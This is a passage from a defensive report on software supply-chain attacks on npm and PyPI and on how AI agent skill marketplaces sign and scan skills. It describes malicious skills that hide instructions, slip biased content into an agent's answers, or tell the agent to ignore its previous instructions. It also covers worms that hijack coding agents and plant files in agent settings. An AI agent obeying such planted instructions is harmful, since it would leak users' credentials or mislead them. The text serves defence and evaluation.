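For many packages, a build process turns the source code into a different set of files, so a signature on the finished package doesn't show whether it matches the public source code. A *provenance attestation* is a signed statement of which source code and build process produced the package. On npm, Santos-Grueiro explains, the attestation's certificate names the code repository, the workflow (the automated script that built the package) and the branch or tag of the code.

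Registries have also changed how publishers log in. Maintainers traditionally gave the build service an *API token*, a string that lets a program upload packages and may work for years. With *trusted publishing*, the maintainer tells the registry once which workflow may publish, and the workflow then gets a new, short-lived credential for each release. On PyPI, according to Sigstore, projects that publish this way with the standard GitHub workflow produce attestations automatically.

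Users can protect themselves by *pinning*, which means recording exactly what they accept. A version number alone is a weak pin because the user still relies on the registry to supply the right files for that version. A hash identifies the contents, so the installer can reject any other files without knowing who published them. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) advises developers to keep lock files that contain hashes. However, a pinned package misses security fixes until someone updates the pin, and pinning doesn't protect a user if the package was already malicious when they pinned it.

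### Stolen accounts in 2025

In September 2025, attackers phished the maintainer of chalk, debug and other small JavaScript packages. UNU's *The Largest npm Supply Chain Attack* puts the total at 18 packages with over two billion weekly downloads. Researchers found the malware in under an hour, and the attackers got only about $500 in cryptocurrency, according to Expert Insights' *Massive Supply Chain Breach Hits npm*.

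Shai-Hulud, which appeared a few days later, was a worm, a program that spreads by itself. According to Trend Micro, it also began with phishing, through an email that looked like a security alert from npm. The worm searched each developer's machine for passwords and tokens, then used them to publish infected versions of other packages. GitHub, which runs npm, heard about the attack on 14 September, according to The Record's *CISA urges orgs to review software after 'Shai-Hulud' supply chain compromise*. The worm had reached over 500 packages by the time CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued its alert, *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). A second wave started on 21 November and went unnoticed for three days. BeyondMachines reports that it used more than 350 maintainers' accounts and that counts of infected packages range from 492 to 1,000.

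npm signs every release with the registry's own key. That signature was no help here, since the infected versions really did come from npm.

Attestations could have helped when Nx, a popular build tool, was compromised. The attackers stole a publishing token through a flaw in one of the project's automated workflows, and their malware used AI coding agents already installed on victims' machines to look for secrets. Santos-Grueiro lists eight malicious releases. They lacked the provenance attestations that earlier Nx releases carried, so an installer that checked for this difference would have had reason to refuse all eight. The package manager pnpm introduced an optional rule of this kind in November 2025, after the attack.

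### Valid provenance on malicious packages in 2026

In May 2026 attackers compromised TanStack, a family of web development libraries, without stealing a password or a long-lived token. Unit 42 traces what they did:

1. They proposed a change to the project from their own copy of its code. One of TanStack's workflows automatically ran code from the proposal.
2. That code left poisoned files in a cache that the project's release workflow also used.
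3. Eight hours later, a real maintainer updated the project. The release workflow started, loaded the poisoned files and ran them.
4. The attackers' program read the workflow's short-lived publishing credential out of the computer's memory and used it to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes.

Outside researchers noticed within about twenty minutes, but the worm was already spreading through other publishers' accounts. By the end of the day, Unit 42 had counted 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages, including the official JavaScript library for Mistral's AI models. Grafana Labs, one of the companies hit, later published a review of the ransom incident that followed. Outside investigators found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the software Grafana delivers to customers.

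The TanStack packages had valid attestations. Unit 42 calls this the first documented case of a worm producing packages with valid attestations at Build Level 3 of SLSA, a framework for grading how well a build process resists tampering. The attestations correctly identified TanStack's release workflow, but that workflow had malware inside it.

The same thing happened in June to packages from Red Hat, after attackers took over an employee's GitHub account. Other attackers that year still used the older method of stealing a maintainer's login. In *Batten Down Your Packages*, Vanderlee and Carrera (2026) attribute the compromise of axios, a package that lets programs communicate over the web, to a North Korean group that tricked the package's maintainer. Google, their employer, helped affected customers in at least 13 countries.

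ChainDrop, a variant of the TanStack worm, spread in August. Microsoft believes it began with stolen maintainer credentials, and found that it could also publish through a project's trusted workflow, with valid provenance. Microsoft counted over 400 infected packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports a higher count from the security company Aikido. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) indicates its potential reach. The worm also planted files in the settings folders that Claude and the code editor Visual Studio Code read, so opening an infected project could restart it.

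| Attack in 2026 | How the attackers got in | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| axios, March | Tricked the maintainer and took over the account | One package with over 100 million weekly downloads; removed within three hours | Vanderlee and Carrera |
| LiteLLM, March | Stole a publishing token | Over 119,000 downloads in about two and a half hours | PyPI |
| TanStack, May | Hijacked the release workflow | 169 npm packages by the end of the day | Unit 42 |
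| @antv, May | Took over a maintainer's account | 323 packages in about an hour | Unit 42 |
| Red Hat, June | Took over an employee's GitHub account | At least 32 packages with about 80,000 weekly downloads | Unit 42 |
| ChainDrop, August | Probably stole maintainers' credentials | Over 400 packages | Microsoft |

### LiteLLM, a connector that agents depend on

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets programs call language models from many companies through a single interface. Trend Micro notes that advanced coding agents include it as a component, often without the user choosing it. A machine that runs it is likely to hold keys for several paid AI services.

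The attackers got LiteLLM's PyPI token through an earlier compromise involving Trivy, a security scanner. They used it to publish versions that copied passwords, keys and files to a remote server. The first report reached PyPI after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and PyPI blocked the packages 1 hour and 12 minutes after that. In a related attack on Telnyx, a library for phone and messaging services, reporting and blocking took 3 hours and 42 minutes in total. According to Trend Micro, someone noticed the LiteLLM malware only because a bug made it keep starting copies of itself until the machine crashed.

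PyPI used the attack to estimate how many people pin their packages. The 119,000 downloads over 152 minutes come to about 780 a minute. LiteLLM normally gets around 1,700 a minute, so between 40% and 50% of installations were taking the newest version. The rest had asked for a specific earlier version and did not get the malware.

### How many packages have attestations, and who checks them

Estimates of how many packages have attestations depend heavily on which packages one counts. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, surveyed npm, PyPI and the main registries for Rust and Ruby, and found attestations on the latest release of only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages. Santos-Grueiro found them on 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones, but included only packages with at least four releases since April 2024. Registries contain many abandoned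 packages, which probably explains most of the difference. PyPI's review of the year (2025) reports that 17% of uploads included an attestation.

Checking signatures appears to be much rarer than signing, and installers usually don't require it. NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, can add its own signature to packages, but *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that installation does not enforce the check by default. pnpm's rule against weaker evidence is also off by default. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned it on, and 37.1% of those had made exceptions.

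With the rule on, one version of pnpm could not install 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages. Among recently updated packages, 7.6% failed to install. Of the 16 failures, 14 came from a single release, semver 6.3.1, a real security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for people still using an older version. The release had no provenance, so pnpm warned of a possible takeover.

Besides raising these false alarms, the rule catches only a minority of attacks. Santos-Grueiro examined 1,654 packages that attackers had compromised since April 2023, and only 17.5% had any earlier evidence for the rule to compare. That figure is uncertain because two campaigns account for about half of those packages. The rule also checks only what kind of evidence is present, not whose name is on it. In a separate set of 12 reconstructed attacks, it flagged 17 malicious releases, but the attackers could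 have got 15 of them through by using the access they already had to add their own evidence.

A better check would compare the signer's identity from one release to the next. Comparing the full name on the certificate flags 75.8% of packages with at least two keyless-signed releases, mostly because the name includes a branch or tag that changes routinely. Leaving out the branch or tag reduces the share to 13.9%. That rate would be much more practical for an installer, but the TanStack packages would still pass the check.

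Another option is to rebuild the package from its public source and compare the result with the published version. Solarin and colleagues automated this, and 53% to 87% of completed rebuilds matched, depending on the registry. This comparison could expose attacks like ChainDrop, where many infected versions had no matching change in the source code. Checking skills should be simpler because most are plain text and scripts that need no building.

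### What better logins, short-lived credentials and waiting achieved

PyPI has required two-factor login for publishers since the start of 2024. The benefit is hard to measure because prevented attacks leave no record, but the attacks that succeeded show its limits. A fake website can pass a user's six-digit code on to the real one. A hardware security key prevents this by checking the site's address, and by the end of 2025 more than 52% of PyPI's active users had a phishing-resistant second factor. Even these don't stop a thief with an API token, because a program using a token does not log in. ChainDrop tested whether each npm token it stole could bypass two-factor checks. npm plans to block such tokens from publishing directly, starting around January 2027, according to *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (Gooding, 2026).

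GitHub has added two protections aimed more directly at the recent attacks. Important npm accounts now become read-only for 72 hours after a change of email address, a change the axios attacker had made. Since May 2026, maintainers can also use *staged publishing*, where a new release waits until a person approves it with a second factor. If TanStack had set its workflow to stage releases only, the stolen credential could have queued 84 packages for approval but not published them. Staged publishing is optional, and it works only if maintainers look at what they are approving.

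Trusted publishing has spread quickly on PyPI, to more than 50,000 projects and over 20% of uploads. It removes the need for a long-lived token like the one the LiteLLM attackers stole, and LiteLLM and Telnyx both adopted it afterwards. Santos-Grueiro found that attackers had published 119 of 4,229 malicious versions (about 3%) through a project's own trusted workflow. That low share is encouraging, but many of the attacked packages did not use trusted publishing, so attackers had little need to get round it.

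Waiting before accepting new versions has the clearest measured benefit. In the 12 attacks that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, the malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day delay would have kept out 36 of the 41 releases, and a seven-day delay would have kept out 40. pnpm now waits a day by default, but accepts a newer version if no older one fits. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating packages, waits three days but lets security fixes through immediately.

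The result comes from attacks that someone discovered and wrote up, so it is weak evidence about malware that stays hidden. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) reports on eight malicious npm packages that attackers had published since August 2023. No sensible waiting period would have been long enough to cover that. Another worry is that if everyone waits, nobody will run the new version and notice the problem. Security companies help by scanning new packages without waiting for users, but the problem with LiteLLM was discovered only after a computer crashed.

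npm made another change in July 2026, when version 12 stopped packages from running scripts during installation unless the user allows it. Gooding notes that nearly all the worms and password stealers since late 2025 had relied on such scripts. Attackers have alternatives. Six days after the release, Microsoft found malware in packages for AsyncAPI, a standard for describing messaging systems, that ran when a program loaded the package. Antipov (2026), in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*, describes a September worm that hit both registries and also waited for someone to run the code. Skill scripts also run at the time of use, so npm's change protects a skill's users only if the skill installs npm packages along the way.

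### One signed skill and five events

Suppose a bookkeeper named Ana publishes a skill called invoice-total. It contains a SKILL.md file and a script that adds up invoices, and it downloads the current tax rates from her server each time it runs. Ana signs the whole folder. The user's agent program verifies the signature before installing the skill.

| Event | Does a signature verify? | What signing achieves |
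|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the script during the download | No, because the hash has changed | Stops the attack |
| A stranger publishes invoice-totals, with an extra "s" | Yes, in the stranger's name | Nothing, unless someone compares the names |
| A thief takes over Ana's account and releases a new version | Yes, if the thief can also sign as Ana | Makes the release traceable; stops it if the signing key is out of reach |
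| Ana adds code that copies users' invoices | Yes | Makes the release traceable to Ana |
| Ana's server starts sending hidden instructions with the tax rates | Yes, because the signed files are the same | Nothing |

Signing is strongest against tampering in transit, but none of the npm and PyPI attacks described above involved it. The attackers published through the registry, using access the registry accepted. Signing would still help when skills pass through mirrors or other sites that copy them, because users would not have to trust every site in between.

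To catch the lookalike, the agent program would need to know that the user wanted Ana's skill. It could show the publisher's name at installation, but that wouldn't help a user who has never heard of Ana. Registries can do more. PyPI automatically flags new projects whose names resemble existing ones, and a similar check might have caught ClawHavoc's misspelt versions of "clawhub".

If someone steals Ana's account, whether they can sign an update depends on where she keeps her key. If it is on a separate hardware device, the thief can publish but can't sign, and the agent program can refuse the update. With keyless signing, whoever controls the account can usually sign as well. Keeping the key in an ordinary file isn't much better. Toolmark, a small signing tool described in *Ed25519 signing for AI agent skills*, keeps the private key in the user's home folder, where a worm that searches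 a developer's machine for credentials could easily take it.

Ana could include the hash of the tax rates file in the signed folder, so that the skill would reject any other file. The skill could then no longer use new rates without a new release, which the marketplace could check. She could instead sign each rates file separately, which would protect users from someone who broke into her server, but not from Ana herself. The publisher of money-radar, for example, could have signed every version of its product list.

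### Who signs and verifies skills today

Signed skills come mostly from companies that publish their own collections. NVIDIA signs its skills, but users must install and run a separate tool to verify them. Chainguard, which sells vetted software, reviews skills and supplies them with provenance. It says that most community registries have no way to verify that a skill is intact. Chainguard has a commercial interest in that claim, but NVIDIA similarly says that many registries can identify who uploaded something, while far fewer let users verify the files afterwards.

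The Agent Skills standard does not require signatures, and many agent programs do not pin versions either. They install skills directly from a code repository and take whatever its main branch contains at that moment. Programs that do record a version number often omit the hash. Judging by the evidence from npm and PyPI, recording hashes and waiting a day before installing new releases would probably prevent more harm than signatures that nobody checks, and neither measure requires cooperation from publishers.

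mcp.directory lists a tool that signs skill folders and keeps a local list of authors the user trusts. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* proposes that registries for AI packages sign what they distribute, so that an installer can tell which registry a package came from. This would help when a private and a public package share a name and the installer picks the wrong one. Red Hat proposes using Sigstore to sign the "card" that describes an agent to other software.

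Santos-Grueiro suggests letting publishers declare in advance which workflows may release a package. The registry could then refuse releases from any other workflow, and installers would not have to guess from past behaviour. A similar feature on the web sets a discouraging precedent. Browsers once let sites declare which keys visitors should accept, but few sites did, many of those made mistakes, and a site that changed its keys could lock out its own visitors. Chrome eventually removed the feature.

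### Revocation, accountability and the cost of a name

Even when signing doesn't stop an attack, it can make the cleanup faster and more accurate. In 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a Python library for computer vision. Martin-Jones explains in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that responders could audit the attack because the project used trusted publishing and attestations. Two of the malicious releases had come through the project's own workflow, and two later ones had come from an old API token that nobody had cancelled. If the project had fixed only the workflow, the attackers could still have used the token to publish.

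Signatures also let a marketplace block exact files by their hash, wherever they have been copied, or block everything from one signer. Blocking by signer would have worked well against the early malicious skills, since a handful of accounts published so many of them. But if a thief has used an honest developer's account, blocking the signer also removes the developer's real work. A log with reliable timestamps lets the marketplace block only what the account signed after the theft.

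But a blocked signer can open another account. This is the best argument for tying signatures to verified legal names, as phone platforms have begun to require of developers. The objection is that such a rule would fall hardest on hobbyists and on people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as someone who may be in danger if they are named as the publisher of a tool for avoiding censorship.

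Most of what signing does well doesn't require a legal name. An installer needs to confirm that an update comes from whoever published the previous version, and a pseudonym is enough for that. Keyless certificates can already name a repository or an account instead of a person, and they leave small developers with no keys to manage. Signing still takes some work, because trusted publishing on PyPI supports only certain build services, and a person who uploads files by hand gets no attestation. If marketplaces hid unsigned skills, hobbyists would have to set up an automated release process for what may be a single page of text.

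A marketplace could reasonably accept pseudonyms for most skills and require a verified name for those that handle money or passwords. But a skill's signature would still verify if a criminal had borrowed or bought a real name, or if an honest publisher had sold the project to someone else, as has happened with browser extensions.

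## Scanning skills before they are published

A signature identifies a skill's publisher but doesn't show what the skill does. OpenClaw processes thousands of new releases a day on ClawHub, far more than people could read. Marketplaces therefore use *scanners*, which judge whether a skill is malicious by examining its files, running it in isolation, or both.

Three figures describe how well a scanner works. *Recall* is the share of malicious skills that it flags, *precision* is the share of flagged skills that are malicious, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless skills that it flags. A scanner that flagged everything would have perfect recall, so researchers often report F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. The formula is F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

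### Three ways to examine a skill

The simplest method is to search a skill's files for known patterns, such as a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it, or a file whose hash matches known malware. VirusTotal, a Google service, combines the results of about 70 antivirus engines with lists of suspect web addresses. Pattern matching is fast, but it doesn't detect purpose. It can flag the many legitimate tools that install themselves with a download-and-run command, and it can miss an instruction to blind-copy a stranger on every email, which matches no virus signature.

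Counting how many times malware rules match a skill doesn't help much in telling whether the skill is malicious. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) ran a large set of general malware rules over 140 skills. The rules matched an average of 106 times per harmless skill and 60 times per malicious one.

The second method is to have a language model read the skill and compare what the skill claims to do with what it tells the agent to do. *SkillLite* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) splits this job into steps so that a small model on local hardware can manage it. Fixed rules first collect every sensitive action in the files. The model then works out from SKILL.md what the skill is for and what access it should need, and judges whether the actions fit. For example, a skill that deploys software needs to use the network and run commands, while one that formats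 documents probably doesn't.

A language model can catch the email instruction, but it has to infer intent from text, and harmless skills also request keys and install helper programs. The model also can't examine code that the skill will download later.

The third method is to run the skill in a sandbox with fake passwords and record which files it opens, which programs it starts and which addresses it contacts. This can expose downloaded code and disguised scripts. It misses anything that doesn't happen during the test, including the dormant triggers that Liu and colleagues found. It is also weaker against attacks made only of instructions. An agent that gives biased advice opens no unusual file or connection. Guo and colleagues therefore had to use a language model to judge whether such attacks had worked.

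Truong-Le and colleagues measured what the methods contribute in combination. They gave the same group of language models different evidence about 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills:

| Evidence given to the models | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | False alarms, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's contents | 54 | 21 |
| Contents and pattern matches | 28 | 3 |
| Contents and sandbox records | 63 | 5 |
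| All three | 68 | 5 |

Sandbox records helped the models most. Pattern matches alone made the models much too reluctant to call a skill malicious, but they helped when combined with the sandbox records.

The sandbox's benefit may not have come entirely from running the skills. The agent inside it, Claude Opus 4.8, was told to try each skill on dummy data, skip anything dangerous, and record what it skipped and why. The records therefore included a strong model's assessment of the skills' instructions, which the weaker models making the decision could use. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to show Opus the files without letting it run anything.

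One of the five false alarms involved a skill called research-lookup. Its documentation included a download-and-run command from the vendor's normal setup instructions, and its script sent an API key to the service the key was for. The system's report described the installation command as harmless, and the sandbox score was below the threshold for malware. The final verdict was still "malware", with a score of 92 out of 100.

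### What the benchmarks found

Real malicious skills, such as the 703 that Guo and colleagues collected from ClawHub, are too alike to test a scanner thoroughly. For their benchmark, MalSkillBench, published in June 2026, they therefore had a language model insert attacks into harmless skills. They ran each result in a sandbox and kept the 3,214 in which the attack worked or the agent recognised and refused it. Together with the 703 real skills and 27 examples from scanners' own test files, this made 3,944 malicious skills. For comparison, they used 4,000 popular ClawHub skills that they assumed were harmless.

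They tested 12 scanner configurations. The best F1 was 88.6%, from a scanner made by the software company Sentry, which combines fixed rules with a language model. These four show the range:

| Scanner | Overall recall | Recall on injected code | Recall on instruction attacks | False alarms, of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, rules and language model | 98.4% | 99.8% | 97.6% | 937 |
| Cisco, rules and language model | 92.7% | 96.5% | 83.1% | 1,465 |
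| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, language model | 86.6% | 99.2% | 74.8% | 620 |
| Cisco, rules only | 35.6% | 46.9% | 18.7% | 384 |

The paper's abstract differs from its detailed results on the best scanner, Sentry. The abstract says Sentry caught 98.4% of injected code but that its performance collapsed on instruction attacks. In the detailed results, 98.4% is Sentry's recall on the whole benchmark, and the scanners whose recall fell steeply were others. Their recall fell most on attacks that insert biased content into an agent's answers, the category that fits money-radar. AI-Infra-Guard caught only 35.8% of these attacks, and Cisco's scanner with a language model caught 32.1%.

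Sentry's weakness is false alarms, since it flagged nearly a quarter of the harmless skills. Guo and colleagues ran the language-model scanners on small, inexpensive models, so better models might reduce the errors. They think the underlying difficulty is that the same action can be a normal step in one skill and an attack in another.

VirusTotal's detection rate depended almost entirely on the sample. It caught 21.6% of the full benchmark but 87.9% of the 703 real skills. Most of the real skills delivered conventional malware through a fake prerequisite, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of those. It caught only 9.1% of the real skills that stole credentials by other means. VirusTotal would be very useful to a marketplace facing another campaign like ClawHavoc, but much less useful against an attacker who relied on instructions.

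VirusTotal raised only four false alarms, but that figure probably flatters it. The 4,000 harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal.

Guo and colleagues also tried tools built for other jobs, including scanners for code packages and detectors of prompt injection. Some caught nearly every malicious skill by flagging nearly every skill, and one flagged all 4,000 harmless ones. When a skill counted as malicious only if Sentry's scanner and two of these tools all flagged it, the false-alarm rate fell below 2%, but the share of malicious skills caught also fell, to about 36%.

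Scanners also struggle with skills from unfamiliar sources. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined skills from 13 public collections in *MaliciousSkillBench* (a separate benchmark with a similar name) and trained simple text classifiers on them. When the training and test skills came from the same mixture, the best classifier averaged an F1 of 0.932 across the malicious and harmless classes. When the test skills came from collections it had not trained on, the average fell to 0.665. It still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills, but it also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones, apparently in part because it had learned what each collection looked like. Ready-made scanners in the same study tended to flag few harmless skills but missed many malicious ones.

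Ou and colleagues found a smaller drop when they moved from generated attacks to real ones. Their small-model method had an F1 of 0.905 on MalSkillBench and 0.807 on a benchmark built from the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed. The method took 19 to 29 seconds per skill, fast enough for a cautious user to check a skill before installing it.

Results for the same product can also differ greatly between studies. In MalSkillBench, Cisco's scanner without a language model caught 36% of malicious skills and raised false alarms on about 10% of harmless ones. In a November 2026 study by Truong-Le and colleagues, it caught 91% and raised false alarms on 33 of 60 harmless skills. That study counted any alert, however minor, as a malicious verdict, which probably explains much of the difference. Adding a small language model made the scanner worse in the same study: it caught 85%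 of malicious skills (68 of 80) and raised 40 false alarms.

Their own combined method also caught 68 of the 80, with five false alarms. The comparison was uneven because they used a model with 122 billion parameters to make the final decision and gave Cisco's scanner one with 8 billion. The combined method's precision was 93% (68 correct flags out of 73), among the best results here, but a marketplace should expect much lower precision in practice.

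### From test results to a real marketplace

More than half the skills in that test were malicious, while on a real marketplace nearly all are harmless. With so many harmless skills to scan, even a scanner with a low false-alarm rate flags more harmless skills than malicious ones.

If *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

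Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills and confirmed that 157 were malicious. This example assumes that the rest were harmless. The combined method has a recall of 85% (68/80) and a false-alarm rate of 8.3% (5/60).

- It would catch 0.85 × 157, or about 133 malicious skills, and miss 24.
- It would also flag 0.083 × 98,223, or about 8,185 harmless skills.
- Its precision would be 133 / (133 + 8,185), or 1.6%.

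At the start of February 2026, Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub. The same scanner would catch about 290 of them and raise about 210 false alarms, for a precision of 58%. Its recall and false-alarm rate are the same in both cases, and only the share of malicious skills has changed.

The same calculation for three scanners in MalSkillBench shows the trade-off:

| Scanner | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision, 157 in 98,380 | Precision, 341 in 2,857 |
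|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong-Le and colleagues' combined method | 85% | 8.3% | 1.6% | 58% |
| Sentry, rules and language model | 98.4% | 23.4% | 0.7% | 36% |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 2.1% | 2.2% | 65% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 26% | 97% |

Only VirusTotal has reasonable precision at the lower rate of malicious skills, but its false-alarm rate is the one in doubt. It would also miss 123 of the 157 malicious skills, unless they resembled the fake-prerequisite skills it catches well.

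A marketplace that blocked every skill the combined method flagged would turn away one in 12 harmless skills. On the large indexes, it would turn away about 60 harmless skills for each malicious one. Automatic blocking makes more sense for evidence that is rarely wrong, such as a file that matches known malware. During an attack, a marketplace could reasonably block more skills and deal with the wrongly blocked ones afterwards.

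A mistaken warning does less damage than a mistaken block, but if 98% of warnings are wrong, users have good reason to ignore them. *ClawHub Security Signals* cites research in which software engineers routinely ignored or suppressed warnings from their tools.

Scanning is more useful for deciding what people should review. A reviewer choosing skills at random from the 98,380 would have to read about 627 to find a malicious one, but only about 62 if choosing from the flagged skills. At ten minutes each, reading all the flagged skills would still take one person nearly 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks. A company could do that once, but keeping up with new releases would be harder. Every 1,000 releases would bring about 83 false alarms, which would take 14 hours to read, and ClawHub gets thousands of releases a day.

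Cheap automatic checks could shorten the queue. Holzbauer and colleagues spent about $24, less than a cent each, comparing roughly 3,000 flagged skills with the GitHub projects they came from. This cleared most of the flags, but it only works for skills that have a project to compare.

All the figures for the combined method depend on 60 harmless skills. With five false alarms in 60, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 3% to 18%. On the larger collection, that means 2,700 to 18,000 false alarms. Precision would be below 5% even at the lowest rate in that range, so the conclusion holds, but the size of the review team would vary nearly sevenfold. The researchers also took many of the harmless skills from a public list without checking them independently.

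The method would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 740 for half its flags on the larger collection to be correct. A test on 60 skills can't show that the rate is this low, because many worse scanners would also usually raise no false alarms in a test that small. Showing it with 95% confidence would require testing about 2,200 harmless skills with no false alarms.

### ClawHub's screening

ClawHub began with open publication, and attackers exploited this almost immediately. On 9 February, Underhill (2026) reported in *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* that the marketplace had begun scanning skills after the discovery of hundreds of malicious ones.

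According to OpenClaw's description of the new process, ClawHub packed each published skill into a single file, computed its hash and checked VirusTotal for an existing verdict. If there was none, ClawHub uploaded the skill. VirusTotal's Code Insight, which uses Google's Gemini model, then read the instructions and scripts. ClawHub approved skills with a benign verdict, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also rescanned every active skill daily.

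Daily scans can catch malware that antivirus companies have only recently learned to recognise, but not changes to content that a skill fetches while it runs, such as money-radar's product list. OpenClaw acknowledged in its announcement that the scan was "not a silver bullet" and that a carefully written prompt injection might not show up in a threat database.

OpenClaw also used an AI agent to look for risks specific to agents, and this grew into a review system called ClawScan. On 1 June 2026 OpenClaw announced a collaboration with NVIDIA that added SkillSpector, a scanner combining fixed rules with a language model. ClawScan now gives an OpenAI model the results from VirusTotal, SkillSpector and OpenClaw's own pattern matching, along with the skill's origin and moderation history. The model then classifies the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious.

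ClawScan checks a skill before it appears in the catalogue, whereas the February scan ran after publication. The NVIDIA collaboration also introduced Skill Cards, which list each skill's publisher, origin, abilities and scan results. ClawHub verifies these details itself rather than relying on the publisher's description.

*ClawHub Security Signals*, by staff of the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, covers 67,453 skills as they stood on 31 May. ClawScan rated 61.9% of them clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% (206 skills) malicious. By reserving "malicious" for so few skills, ClawHub avoids blocking thousands of honest publishers, but it puts a warning on more than a third of skills.

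The "suspicious" label covers both careless omissions and possible attacks. One suspicious skill controls Roku television devices and comes from a known OpenClaw maintainer. It is a real tool, but it also accepts commands through Telegram without clearly telling users or controlling who can send them. Another suspicious skill had a VirusTotal detection and contained text telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions.

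The three scanners that feed ClawScan rarely all flag the same skill. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of skills, VirusTotal 7.7% and the pattern matcher 6.6%, but all three flagged only 0.7%. Of the 206 malicious skills, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. No scanner flagged 50 of them, and ClawScan based its verdicts on those skills' origin and moderation history.

OpenClaw and NVIDIA attribute the disagreement to the scanners' different jobs. VirusTotal looks for malware, while SkillSpector looks for excessive access and undisclosed behaviour, so ClawHub shows SkillSpector's findings as advice and does not block a skill on them alone. This explanation fits the results, but it doesn't show that ClawScan is right. ClawScan receives VirusTotal's findings as part of its evidence, so its agreement with VirusTotal is not independent confirmation.

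Xiong and Zhang compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. Two people with security experience examined 180 skills without seeing the scan results, then settled their disagreements by discussion. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that deserved human review, so a flagged skill was not necessarily malicious.

| Scanner on ClawHub | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 67% |
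| Pattern matching | 22% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% |

Reviewers judged that 24% of the skills no scanner had flagged should have been flagged. These rates come from 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archived copy, so they may not hold for the whole marketplace. But they show that a clean result is far from a guarantee that a skill is safe. User feedback doesn't make up for this either, since 78% of listings had neither a star nor a comment in June.

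Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026. Three repeated known patterns. Two TradingView skills copied ClawHavoc's method, yet one had a "Pass" from ClawHub's automatic audit. The third, omnicogg, delivered Atomic Stealer from a server that earlier reports had identified. The security company JFrog had exposed omnicogg in March, yet people could still download it in mid-May.

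Attackers can design a skill to get past a particular scanner, as omnicogg's publisher did, and Truong-Le and colleagues did not test their method against such attempts. But the TradingView skills suggest a simpler failure, because their fake prerequisite was several months old and publicly documented, and ClawHub could have searched for that pattern without any advance in language models. Detecting the other two skills, money-radar and letssendit, would have required judging their purpose.

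Unit 42's cases predate the NVIDIA collaboration, so they can't show how well the present process works. SkillSpector may help with skills like money-radar, where the problem is undisclosed behaviour. There is less reason to expect it to help with malware, because it flagged 14 of the 206 malicious skills.

### Other skill marketplaces

Other marketplaces screen skills too, but often without controlling the files that users install. Holzbauer and colleagues compared three of them in March 2026:

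| Marketplace | Where users get the files | Screening | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | ClawHub itself | VirusTotal and OpenClaw's own scanner | 46.8% |
| Skills.sh | The publisher's GitHub project | Scanners from several outside companies | 23.0% |
| SkillsDirectory | Its website, or GitHub through its command-line tool | Moderated submissions and more than 50 fixed rules | 6.0% |

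The last column is a poor guide to which marketplace is safest, because each marketplace uses different scanners. On Skills.sh alone, the outside scanners' flag rates ranged from 3.8% to 13.8%. Holzbauer and colleagues ran two more scanners there. Of the 27,111 skills that all five scanners examined, at least one scanner flagged 8,402, but all five flagged only 33.

Strict rules based on these flags would remove much of what people use. If Skills.sh dropped every project containing a flagged skill, it would lose 46% of its projects, and 61% of those with the most-installed skills. Large projects contain many skills, so there are more chances for one to be flagged by mistake.

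Skills.sh also has no submission step at which it could stop a skill. It lists a skill only after someone has installed it through the site's command-line tool with usage reporting on. Publishers on ClawHub and SkillsDirectory at least have to log in with a GitHub account.

Scanning is less reliable when the marketplace only links to the files, because the publisher, and possibly someone else, can change them after the scan. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills on Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory that pointed to seven abandoned GitHub projects whose addresses a stranger could have taken over. One of those skills had 2,032 downloads. The researchers reserved the account names to prevent this and advised both sites to distribute skills directly, as ClawHub does, so that users receive the files the marketplace scanned.

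## Removing bad software after publication: the record of browser extensions

Some malicious skills pass a scan, and publishers can later add harmful code to skills that were harmless when scanned, so a marketplace also has to find and remove bad software after publication. Skill marketplaces have been doing this for only about a year. Google has run the Chrome Web Store, the largest marketplace for browser extensions, since 2011, and several research teams have measured how well it removes bad extensions.

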